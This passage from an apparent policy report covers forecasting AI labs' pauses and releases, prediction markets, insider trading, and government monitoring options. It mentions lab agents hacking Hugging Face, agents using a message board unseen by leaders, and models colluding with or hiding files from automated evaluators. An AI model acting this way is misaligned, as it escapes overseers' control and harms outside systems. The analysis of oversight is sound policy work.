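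The effect can be large over many forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives each of a series of dangerous events a 60% chance, which would be correct if nobody acted on the warnings. If half of the warnings lead someone to remove the danger, the events will happen only 30% of the time. The forecaster will then look badly overconfident by the usual measure of calibration, though the same forecasts would have looked excellent if everybody had ignored them.

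Ikani argues that warnings which partly avert a threat, or leave people better prepared for it, are neither outright successes nor total failures. That is fair, but any forecaster could use it to excuse a wrong forecast. It is safer to write down conditional forecasts in advance, such as 60% if the lab changes nothing and 20% if it repairs its sandboxes, and then score the one whose condition came true.

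Forecasts can also help to bring about what they predict. Executives may find a pause easier to defend to investors once everyone expects one.

### Preparing to be surprised

Bar assumes that governments cannot avoid strategic surprise altogether, so they should prepare to recover from it. How quickly they recover depends on the kind of surprise. In a "situational" surprise, the victim knows about the threat but thinks it improbable at the time. A "fundamental" surprise comes from something the victim never considered possible.

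Israel's surprise in 1973 was situational. Israel had studied the Egyptian and Syrian armies for years, so once the war began its intelligence services could use capabilities they had been holding back. The United States was worse placed after Pearl Harbor because it could intercept Japanese messages but had very few linguists who could read them, and suspicion of Americans of Japanese origin made it harder to recruit more. Bar thinks extra money only slightly shortens the delay in building such expertise. He recommends picking out unlikely but dangerous scenarios, drawing up watchlists of signs that each may be starting, and building some of the necessary expertise beforehand.

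When warnings are poor, the threshold for acting favors standing preparation over responding to alarms. Suppose an event has a 1% chance each month of costing an agency $1 million, and a $100,000 emergency response would prevent the whole loss. The agency should respond only if the probability is above 10%. At this base rate, an alarm from the detector described earlier raises the probability to only 8%, so the agency should not respond to it. But the expected loss is $10,000 a month, so a standing plan that halves the loss would save $5,000 a month on average. If the plan costs $3,000 a month, the agency should pay for it even without a warning.

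Choosing what to prepare for is harder. From early April 2026, Anthropic put its security ahead of other work and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The incidents it reported in July still surprised it, because they happened in a test environment run by an outside organisation. Anthropic acknowledges that its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by others. Bar calls this the streetlight effect, after the person who looks for lost keys only under the streetlight.

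Anthropic learned of the July incidents by reviewing its past tests after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It could do so only because records of those tests still existed. Keeping such records is useful even when nobody has foreseen a particular incident, whereas a watchlist can include only what its writers have imagined.

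## How accurate forecasters and markets have been

An evaluator who keeps a team free because a forecaster said 44% is relying on the forecaster to give accurate probabilities. Researchers have tested the accuracy of probabilities from intelligence analysts, amateur forecasters, AI models and betting markets, mostly on questions about governments and very little on decisions at AI companies. To decide how far to trust a forecast about a lab, we therefore have to start from the record in other fields and consider how similar the questions were.

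### Canadian intelligence analysts

Between 2005 and 2011, 15 Canadian government analysts covering the Middle East and Africa put probabilities on their forecasts in internal drafts, using a nine-value scale from 0/10 to 10/10. They left the numbers out of the finished reports. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 of these forecasts after two experts from outside the team determined what had happened in each case.

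The analysts' forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their average Brier score was 0.074 (lower is better). Forecasting the base rate for every event would have scored 0.240.

The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, especially on difficult or important questions. Changing every 75% forecast to 90% and every 25% forecast to 10% would have improved their calibration. Mandel and Barnes suggest that the analysts were cautious because they had to defend each forecast to their managers and to sceptical officials. The researchers consider underconfidence a smaller fault than overconfidence, and think an agency can correct it once it knows its own record.

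The questions may also have been fairly easy. One published forecast was that intense distrust would almost certainly stop a country and an armed group from forming a stronger alliance. The analysts wrote their own forecasts, and about a fifth of those with numbers were too vague to judge clearly. Giving the vague ones partial scores raised the average Brier score only to 0.090, so leaving them out does not explain the good result.

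In a follow-up study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) tested whether easy topics explained the analysts' accuracy. They took 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports and converted phrases such as "likely" into numbers where they could. The 2,013 forecasts they could convert were again accurate and underconfident. The analysts did as well on the key judgements at the front of a report as on the rest, which would be surprising if their accuracy came from easy questions.

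The other 1,609 forecasts were worded too imprecisely to convert. Readers can misinterpret even clear phrases. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) found that accuracy fell substantially if readers relied on their own interpretations of the analysts' words.

### American analysts and a classified market

The results from the United States were much less favorable. US intelligence agencies ran a prediction market on a classified network, where analysts bet points instead of money. To compare the market with ordinary analysis, researchers took 99 questions from 41 well-regarded intelligence reports of 2012 to 2014 and posted them on it. The reports used phrases such as "moderate confidence", so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied.

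The market prices were off by 30 percentage points on average, counting an event that happened as 100% and one that didn't as 0%. The probabilities that the readers inferred from the reports were off by 42 points.

A later reanalysis of the same data undermined the market's apparent clear win. Before opening each report, the readers had given their own forecasts, which were about as accurate as the market's, with an average Brier score of 0.194. When they tried to work out what the reports implied, their score worsened to 0.252, slightly worse than answering 50% to everything. Their own opinions had also coloured their interpretations. The experiment may therefore have measured how hard it is to get a number out of an intelligence report more than how good the authors' judgement was.

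Both methods overestimated how often events would happen. Of 15 events that the market put at around 70%, only 4 occurred, compared with 8 of 24 for the reports. Writing or reading a detailed account of how a crisis could unfold may make the crisis seem more likely, and so could reading every day about safety incidents at AI labs.

### The Good Judgment tournament

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, paid teams of academics to compete at forecasting world events. The Good Judgment Project won by recruiting volunteers, training some of them in probability and combining their answers. *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2015) analysed 764,448 of the project's forecasts, made by 1,718 people on 288 questions. The project called its top 2% of forecasters "superforecasters", and they stayed ahead of the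 others in later years.

Friedman and colleagues tested whether the volunteers' exact numbers were more accurate than rough ones. They rounded each forecast to the nearest of three levels, representing low, moderate and high confidence. Rounding made the forecasts less accurate on 86% of the questions, so a forecast of 44% may well convey more information than "moderate".

According to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of the project, IARPA compared the project's best method with intelligence analysts' classified market on 139 questions in 2013 and 2014. The project was 34.7% more accurate. Its method used an algorithm to combine answers from superforecasters and ordinary volunteers. Nobody compared superforecasters alone with analysts who had access to secrets, although the tournament is best known for the claim that superforecasters beat those analysts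 by 30%.

*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, an analysis by the consultancy Arb Research, attributes part of the gap to the two groups' different methods of combining opinions. The rest of the gap is still impressive, because the volunteers had no access to classified information and most of them were not specialists. For the questions in this tournament, secrets seem to have been less useful than a good method of combining many volunteers' guesses.

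Forecasters' accuracy in tournaments may not carry over to AI labs. Tournament questions need a public answer by a deadline, so the organisers could not ask whether a leader had secretly decided something. They also asked about many things that no single person controls, such as elections, exchange rates and peace talks.

Of the tournament's first 100 questions, about 14 clearly depended on a choice that one government or political leader could make alone, such as whether South Africa would grant the Dalai Lama a visa or Turkey would recall its ambassador to France. A looser count of about 25 includes attacks on Iran and prisoner releases that may have been up to a court. The organisers' question labels, listed by Friedman and colleagues, include one for leaders entering or leaving office but none for decisions by a single leader, so there is no ready-made accuracy score for the questions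 most like those about an AI lab.

Superforecasters don't always beat specialists. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave about a 2% chance, and specialists about 9%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both did so in July 2025. Forecasters who underestimate how fast models improve will also expect releases, and the alarming test results that come with them, too late.

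### AI forecasters

AI models now forecast about as well as the best people, at least on the questions used to compare them. The main test is ForecastBench. As Epoch AI explains, it uses only events whose outcomes are still unknown, so no model can have learned the answers in training. Some questions come from prediction markets, and software writes the rest from databases of economic statistics, share prices and armed conflict.

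In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were statistically level with superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts all dated from 2024, so the institute had to estimate how the same people would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but it is right that this estimate becomes less reliable over time.

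From January to April 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus ran a tournament with 173 AI forecasters and 297 scored questions. Its professional human forecasters beat the AIs by a small margin, narrower than before. In July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated that the best AI systems would catch up with the top professionals in about six months, which would be around now.

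A more serious problem for anyone who wants to use these systems on AI labs is that much of the systems' skill may come from the market prices they are shown. On ForecastBench's market questions, each forecaster sees the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked how many had improved on it. By 11 August, the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough resolved questions to judge, 442 had done worse than if they had repeated the price. None had beaten it by more than luck could explain, although one AI system and the superforecasters' median came close.

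Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* makes the related complaint that an entrant can get a decent score by copying market prices, without any forecasting ability of its own. This matters little when the market is busy, but a great deal for a question such as whether a lab will pause next month, which may have no market price at all.

### The Supreme Court and the conclave

Court rulings and papal elections are more like a lab's decisions than exchange rates are, because a small group makes each of them behind closed doors. Outsiders have forecast court rulings fairly well and papal elections very badly.

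Theodore Ruger and colleagues compared a simple statistical model with legal experts at predicting the US Supreme Court's decisions in the term that began in October 2002. The model used a few facts about each case, such as which lower court it came from, and correctly predicted 75% of 68 outcomes, while the experts were right 59% of the time. In 2017 Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman tested a more elaborate model on almost two centuries of rulings, and it was right about 70% of the time. In a separate study, they found that the combined guesses of players in an online prediction contest could be right about 80% of the time.

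These figures are less impressive than they look, because in recent decades the Court has overturned the lower court's ruling in roughly two-thirds of its cases. Always guessing "overturned" would do almost as well as some of the models. Still, the forecasters had a lot of evidence, since the same nine justices vote on dozens of cases a year, explain their reasons in writing and question the lawyers in public before they decide.

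Before the conclave of May 2025, traders on Polymarket and Kalshi, the two largest prediction markets, gave Robert Prevost about a 1% chance of becoming pope. The 133 cardinals elected him on the second day, and he became Leo XIV. Traders had made Pietro Parolin the favourite, at somewhat more than 25%, with Luis Antonio Tagle second. After white smoke showed that the cardinals had chosen a pope, but before his name was announced, traders bid Parolin's price up further, presumably because a quick result seemed to favour the front-runner.

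One event can't show that the prices were wrong, since things with a 1% chance do sometimes happen. But a low average score could easily have hidden the miss. Suppose a market had 20 candidates, with Parolin at 28%, Tagle at 20%, Prevost at 1% and the other 17 at 3% each. After Prevost won, the Brier score averaged over the 20 contracts would be about 0.056, which is close to the perfect score of 0 but worse than the 0.048 from giving every candidate 5%.

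Before Prevost was elected pope, researchers at Bocconi University in Milan mapped the cardinals' connections through shared offices and consecrations, and published rankings that put him first for status within the network. They ranked other cardinals first on other measures, so this wasn't quite a forecast that he would win. But it suggests that studying who has worked with whom can reveal something traders have missed.

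For a forecaster, a lab's frequent releases are more like court cases, while its pauses are closer to a papal conclave because the people who decide on them don't publish their deliberations.

| Forecasts | Questions scored | Result | How many turned on one leader's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian intelligence reports, 2005–2011 | 1,514 | Brier score 0.074, against 0.240 for the base rate | Some, but no published count |
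| US intelligence reports and a classified market | 99 | Reports 42 points from the truth, market 30 | Unknown, since most of the questions are secret |
| Good Judgment and the classified market | 139 | Good Judgment 34.7% more accurate | Unknown for these; 14 to 25 of the tournament's first 100 |
| Superforecasters and specialists on AI and other risks | 38 | About equal | No published count |
| Supreme Court, 2002 term | 68 | Model right in 75% of cases, experts in 59% | None, since nine justices vote |
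| Papal conclave, 2025 | 1 | About 1% for the winner | None, since 133 cardinals voted |

### Forecasts of release dates

Metaculus, Polymarket and Kalshi have all taken forecasts or bets on when AI companies will release new models. GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025 after more than two years of speculation, attracted more attention than most.

Early expectations of GPT-5's release date were inaccurate. In March 2024, Business Insider reported that the model might arrive by the middle of that year, about 12 months too early. Altman wrote in February 2025 that GPT-5 was months away, and in April that it would come in "a few months". By late July, reporters were writing that OpenAI planned to launch it in early August. A trader who put a high probability on August at that point was following the news well, but had no insight into anyone's private deliberations.

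It isn't possible to give a fair Brier score for these markets because nobody appears to have published a set of AI release forecasts with prices at fixed times. Scoring a few memorable contracts picked after the event wouldn't show how accurate the markets are overall. Someone could compile such a set, as Polymarket and Metaculus keep price and forecast histories that would supply much of the data.

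Anyone scoring market prices against launches would have to choose carefully when to sample each price. The fair method is to set the times by the deadline in the question and to include the models that never appeared. Sampling each price a week before the launch leaves out every week in which people expected a launch and none came. Suppose a lab releases a model in 10 weeks out of 50, and a forecaster says "100%, this week" every week. That forecaster gets a perfect score of 0 if only the 10 launch weeks count, but a very poor 0.80 over all 50 weeks.

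Several contracts can also depend on one event. A market might offer bets on a launch by 31 July, by 15 August and by 31 August. If the model comes out on 7 August, that one launch settles all three bets, and a trader who happened to guess the week will appear to have made three correct forecasts.

### Inside trading

Some people who bet on release dates may already know them. In February 2026, OpenAI dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, but it did not name the person or describe the trades. OpenAI said its rules forbid staff to use such information for personal gain, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes the original report in Wired.

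Polymarket records its trades on a public ledger that shows an account's wallet but not its owner. The financial data company Unusual Whales searched this ledger for suspicious bets made since March 2023 on OpenAI. It flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets, using criteria such as account age, trading history and bet size. Many of the flagged bets concerned launch dates, including those of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora.

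The largest cluster of well-timed bets came before OpenAI launched its web browser in October 2025. According to Gizmodo, the owners of 13 wallets with no previous activity bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date. They had opened all 13 within 40 hours of the announcement. Reporters also noticed well-timed bets shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5.2 that December.

These trades are suspected insider trading, but this has not been proved. People open new wallets for innocent reasons, such as privacy, and some win by chance. If 600 new wallets each made a bet with a one-in-ten chance of success, about 60 would win. Others may have found a model's name in an app's code and bet on that, without any inside source. Luck is a poor explanation for the 13 browser wallets, given the size and timing of their bets, but whoever placed those bets could have been an employee, an employee's friend or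 a stranger who saw a leaked invitation.

One flagged bet concerned a decision by a few people rather than a product. After OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, someone opened a wallet, bet on his return and made more than $16,000 before the account became inactive, according to VCPost's *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026). The owner may have had a source in the negotiations. But within three days of the dismissal, nearly all of OpenAI's staff had publicly threatened to leave unless he came back, so someone who only followed the news could have made the same bet.

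Insider trading makes prices more accurate, which is why some people in the industry were relaxed about it. Gizmodo reports that prediction market operators at first indicated they would welcome informed bets. But insider trading can also make a market's accuracy record misleading. Suppose a contract stands at 50% a week before a launch, then insiders buy and it reaches 95% on the last day. The Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.0025. A market that reports its accuracy from final prices will look very accurate, even though outsiders trading a week earlier could predict the launch no better than a coin flip.

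This helps only people who can act within a day or two, and it may not last. Roberts (2026), in *Prediction markets have sparked a golden age of insider trading*, describes insider trading that grew to unprecedented levels within a year but may soon face tougher enforcement. If insiders stop betting, prices in the last days before a launch will probably become less accurate, even if outsiders forecast as well as before.

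### The pauses of 2026

No public market or dated numerical forecast is known to have anticipated OpenAI's summer pause, its September stop, Anthropic's delay to pretraining, or the decisions to withhold Claude Mythos and GPT-6.1 Astra from general release. Many people had warned that a serious incident was coming, and some had called for a pause. But a warning without a date or a probability can't be scored for accuracy, and most people who wanted the labs to stop did not predict that the labs would do so.

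Traders staked hundreds of thousands of dollars on the release date of a web browser, but there was no comparable betting on the decisions that mattered most to governments. Someone may have made a good private forecast of those decisions, and a small market with few traders could have escaped notice.

The disclosure lag is part of the reason. Suppose traders in early July had bet on whether OpenAI would pause frontier training before the end of the month. OpenAI had probably started its pause by then, but announced it only on 18 August. A market that settled on 31 July using public reports would have paid those who bet against a pause. A market on whether OpenAI would resume training by 15 October would also have settled incorrectly, because news of the restart came out only on 23 October.

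Question writers can deal with this secrecy by waiting several months before they settle a bet, or by asking instead whether the company will announce a pause by a certain date. The second version is easier to score but answers a different question. If a pause has a 14% chance and the company would announce half of its pauses by the deadline, the right price is 7%, and anyone who misread that as the chance of a pause would think the market was too low. Insiders would also be more tempted to trade on pauses than in most other markets, because so few people know about them and the price would start low.

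Even a perfect archive of forecasts could not yet show who is good at predicting pauses. The 14% base rate comes from 22 lab-months, three of which brought a pause. Always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.118. A forecaster who gave 40% in each of the three months with a pause and 10% in the other 19 would have scored 0.058. If one of those 40% forecasts had fallen in a month without a pause, the score would have been 0.085. A single month therefore accounts for almost half of the forecaster's apparent advantage over the base rate. Distinguishing skill from luck will take years of pauses, or many more labs that disclose them.

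## Monitoring options for governments

A government can test models before release, demand documents, spy on labs abroad or require companies to report what they are doing, so it doesn't have to rely on leaked model names or betting odds. These methods differ in which decisions they reveal, how early they reveal them, who can evade them and how much they cost. Most are new, but events in 2026 tested several of them.

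### Reporting laws

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models.

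The EU AI Act of 2024 sets a lower threshold, 10²⁵ operations, for its strictest duties on general-purpose models. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
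|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Training run | No notice | No notice | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of knowing that the model will reach it |
| Internal use | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses | Summary every three months | No deadline of its own |
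| Release | Public report by the day of release | Public report by the day of release | Report to the EU's AI Office by the day of release |
| Incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Pause or restart | No notice | No notice | No notice |

The release reports give no advance warning, since a company can publish them on the day of release. But SB 53 applies to most restricted releases, because it defines deployment as giving a model to any third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Anthropic therefore needed a report for Claude Mythos Preview, even though only selected organisations got it.

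The internal-use summaries are more promising, because they cover the decision that is hardest for outsiders to see. In California they go confidentially to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Anthropic gave staff access to Mythos on 24 February 2026. If it had sent a summary at the end of each quarter, the state would have learned of this by 31 March, five weeks after staff got access and five days after the leak. If staff had got access on 1 April instead, the state might not have learned of it until the end of June.

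A company can also legally delay reporting. It must summarise its assessments but need not announce that staff have begun using a model, so it has nothing to send until it finishes an assessment. Europe's rules are weaker still on internal use. The preamble to the EU AI Act exempts models that a company uses purely for internal processes, provided these processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It is unclear whether this exemption covers a lab that uses an unreleased model to build its next one.

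Incident reports could help to forecast pauses, which have often followed incidents. But SB 53 covers only four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

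The break-in at Hugging Face apparently did not qualify. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Mission Local). According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, the first three categories do not apply, and it is unclear whether the fourth does. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

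Even with a broader definition, the law would have given useful notice only if it had also covered what one OpenAI team saw in late May, and if the deadline had run from when that team knew rather than when the leaders did. A report would then have been due in mid-June, about four weeks before the break-in. Counting from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its models to the break-in, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 23 July and a 15-day deadline on 4 August, both after OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

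Victims may notice an incident before the lab does, as Hugging Face did in July, according to KQED. Members of the public can also report incidents under SB 53, though Hugging Face did not know at the time whose agents had attacked it.

These laws cost companies little. SB 53 lets labs use the system cards they already publish as their release reports. The state penalties are also small. California can fine a company at most $1 million per violation, while the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties earns about $1.4 million a day. New York has already cut its maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster. The EU's maximum is higher, at 3% of a provider's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater.

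Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that SB 53 doesn't require anyone outside a company to verify its reports, and that it lets a company drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. The American Enterprise Institute replies that mandatory transparency is the right way to start, because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, also defend the approach as a first step, but they want California to build its capacity to check companies' claims and to make sure it hears enough about serious incidents.

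For forecasting, the secrecy of the reports matters as much as their accuracy. California exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law. From January 2027, the state's emergency office will publish a yearly incident report, but it will give only anonymous totals, so outsiders won't learn from it that a particular lab has a new model in use.

New York's law may be the easiest to improve, because the office that oversees it can add reporting requirements by regulation. The office could require a lab to send a short notice when it starts using a new frontier model internally, pauses work on one, or resumes that work. These notices would cover the decisions that the present rules miss, and a lab could write each one in an hour.

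### Testing before release

In May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) reports that officials had renegotiated agreements from the Biden years. The executive order of 2 June then offered the government up to 30 days of access to a model before other trusted partners get it.

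This framework gives the best notice of a release that any government has arranged, but it is voluntary. It doesn't cover open models or models that a lab plans to keep for its own staff. Officials had still not published the framework as of mid-October, so outsiders can't tell how many models have gone through it or how long the reviews took.

Testing costs more than reporting because the government needs skilled staff and secure computers, and the lab may lose a month of sales. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller and open-source labs also feared the framework could entrench the leading firms, and that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed it.

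The arrangement has also caused friction between allies. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute.

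The British institute had received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch and Claude Opus 4.5 eleven days before. If it has to wait for a 30-day American review, and the lab launches as soon as that review ends, Britain gets no notice. The American position has some logic, because each extra tester is another possible source of leaks. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones, so flaws that a model finds in one country's systems probably exist in the other's too.

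When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, it said it was working with the US government to give international partners access as quickly as possible. On 29 September, six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants Congress to go further and write risk assessments, testing, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of AI development into law.

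### Subpoenas

Regulators, legislators and courts can order a company to hand over documents. This shows who knew what before a decision more clearly than any other method, but usually only long after the decision. In January 2024, for example, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to supply information about their investments and partnerships. It gave them 45 days to reply, and its staff published a report a year later.

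A company can fight a subpoena in court or claim that documents are legally privileged, and it cannot hand over records that were never written. Staff who expect investigators to read their memos may stop writing candid ones, which would leave both investigators and executives less well informed.

Subpoenas are still valuable for forecasting because they can reveal cases that companies have no reason to publicise, in which executives saw a warning and went ahead anyway. Basu mentions a New York Times report of a possible case, in which OpenAI executives dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An investigator with the files could establish what the warnings were and who read them. SB 53 helps a little because it requires a company that redacts a published report to keep the full version for five years.

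### Compute reporting

In a compute report, a lab tells the government how much computing power it is using or plans to use. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required companies to report on training runs above 10²⁶ operations and on very large computing clusters. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a detailed rule that would have required quarterly reports covering, among other things, training runs planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

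That proposal would have revealed a decision to train before training began, which none of the current American laws does. The EU's notice requirement comes closest, because a company usually knows from its plans that a model will cross the threshold. But the requirement applies to companies that put models on the European market, so it probably wouldn't cover a model that a lab never meant to sell.

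Large training runs cross the thresholds quickly. With 50,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, a lab would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days, and with 500,000 it would take about six. A lab could try to stay below a threshold by dividing the work among several smaller models, though SB 53 makes this harder by counting later rounds of training towards the total.

A government could not spot a short pause from quarterly compute figures. If a lab stops a run that uses a fifth of its computing power for two weeks, its total for the quarter falls by only about 3%, even if the chips stand idle. The government would need weekly figures for each large run, which would cost more to prepare and be much more valuable to a thief.

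### Spying on labs

Reporting laws are hard to enforce against labs outside the reach of American and European courts. On 17 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story. SB 53 is not expressly limited to companies based in California, as Morrison Foerster point out, but the state's attorney general would find it hard to collect a fine from a company in Beijing.

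Governments can use intelligence agencies to monitor foreign labs. A well-placed source or an intercepted message could reveal any decision, including internal use and pauses, months ahead, but agencies may also learn nothing. They have usually judged what foreign leaders could do better than what they would do, and there is no reason to expect AI executives to be easier to predict. Collection is also expensive, and sources who are exposed can be imprisoned or killed. Its record against AI labs is secret. Cooperation is cheaper where it is possible, and Amodei praises the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report incidents.

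US law sharply restricts the use of the same methods at home. To wiretap a company incorporated in the United States inside the country for intelligence purposes, the government needs an order from a special court, which must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence, also bars agencies other than the FBI from collecting foreign intelligence inside the country to learn about the domestic activities of "US persons", a term that normally includes such companies. Neither rule would permit spying on OpenAI just to learn whether it will pause next month.

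Despite these limits, agencies can lawfully read what companies publish and accept information they volunteer, as the National Security Agency does under the June order. The FBI can also investigate a foreign attempt to steal a model's weights, and might learn a good deal about unreleased models while doing so.

The limits apply only to the American government. A Chinese agency trying to learn what Anthropic's staff are using faces no comparable rule, so the Chinese government could learn of an internal deployment in San Francisco before Congress does.

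### Automated evaluators

In June 2026, the economist Jason Abaluck proposed in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* that governments use AI models to monitor the labs from inside. He argues that existing rules take effect only after a model shows a dangerous ability, which may be too late, and that forecasts could trigger action earlier.

A government agency or its contractor would build several forecasting systems from different frontier models. Each system would have read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every frontier lab, and would estimate the probability of specified disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if a lab's current plans went ahead. If the combined estimate crossed a set threshold, the regulator would pause development and send in human auditors. Work could resume once the estimated risk of resuming had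 stayed low enough for a fixed period.

Each forecast would be as precise as a betting contract. In one hypothetical example, OpenAI makes a model called GPT-7 generally available to developers before 1 June 2028 without stronger safeguards against biological misuse. The evaluators would estimate the chance that an AI-assisted biological incident then kills at least a million people by 1 June 2029, with GPT-7 as a substantial cause.

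The evaluators would run on sealed computers with no outside connection and release only their probabilities and a confidential explanation for the regulator. Labs would not know which models were evaluating them, which should make it harder for a lab's own model to collude with an evaluator. Abaluck proposes punishing deliberate concealment with large fines, loss of permission to train models and, in some cases, prosecution.

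No other option would give as early a view of training and internal use. An evaluator reading OpenAI's logs from May 2026, for instance, might have noticed the agents' message board weeks before the company's leaders understood it. But nobody has tested this, and an evaluator can't read what a lab or a model has hidden from it.

It would also be hard to tell whether the forecasts were accurate. Abaluck wants to test the evaluators first on more frequent events, such as release dates and minor security failures, and to use human superforecasters alongside them until the evaluators prove as accurate as the humans. That would show whether inside access improves forecasts of ordinary events, and would be the first real test of how well someone with access to a company's files can predict its release decisions. It would show much less about the accuracy of disaster forecasts. Suppose the evaluators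 give each of 20 possible disasters a 1% chance. If they are right, there is an 82% chance that none happens, but if the true risk is 5% each, there is still a 36% chance of that.

The most important forecasts might never be scored, because if an estimate of 12% leads to a pause, nobody finds out what would have happened if the lab had gone ahead with its plans.

Using the highest of the separate risks as the headline figure, an option Abaluck suggests, can understate the total risk. With five independent risks of 4% each, the headline figure would be 4%, so a regulator with a 10% threshold would not act, even though the chance of at least one disaster would be about 18%.

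Even so, a rule of this kind would make pauses easier to predict for anyone with access to the estimates, because they would be forecasting a number rather than an executive's judgement. They could also make a lot of money by trading on their forecasts.

### The options compared

| Option | Decision it reveals | How early | Who can evade it | Cost | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal-use summaries | Internal deployment | Up to three months late, or more | Labs that are slow to assess a model | Low | Confidential |
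| Incident reports | Possible pauses | 1 to 15 days after discovery | Labs whose incidents fall below the threshold | Low | Did not cover the Hugging Face break-in |
| Testing before release | Release | Up to 30 days ahead | Labs that decline or do not release, and open models | Medium | Rules unpublished, allies in dispute |
| Subpoenas | Any past decision | Months or years late | Labs that go to court or write little down | High | Better for history than for warning |
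| Compute reports | Training | Up to six months ahead under the US proposal | Labs that split up their runs | Low | US proposal abandoned |
| Intelligence collection | Any, but only at foreign labs | Unpredictable | Labs with good security | High | Secret |
| Automated evaluators | Training and internal use | At once, if they work | Labs or models that hide files | High | None |

A government that wanted to monitor every stage cheaply would start with compute reports and timely notices of internal use, pauses and restarts. Most of the effort so far has gone into releases, which are the easiest decisions to observe without laws requiring disclosure.

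### Whether release rules keep models inside

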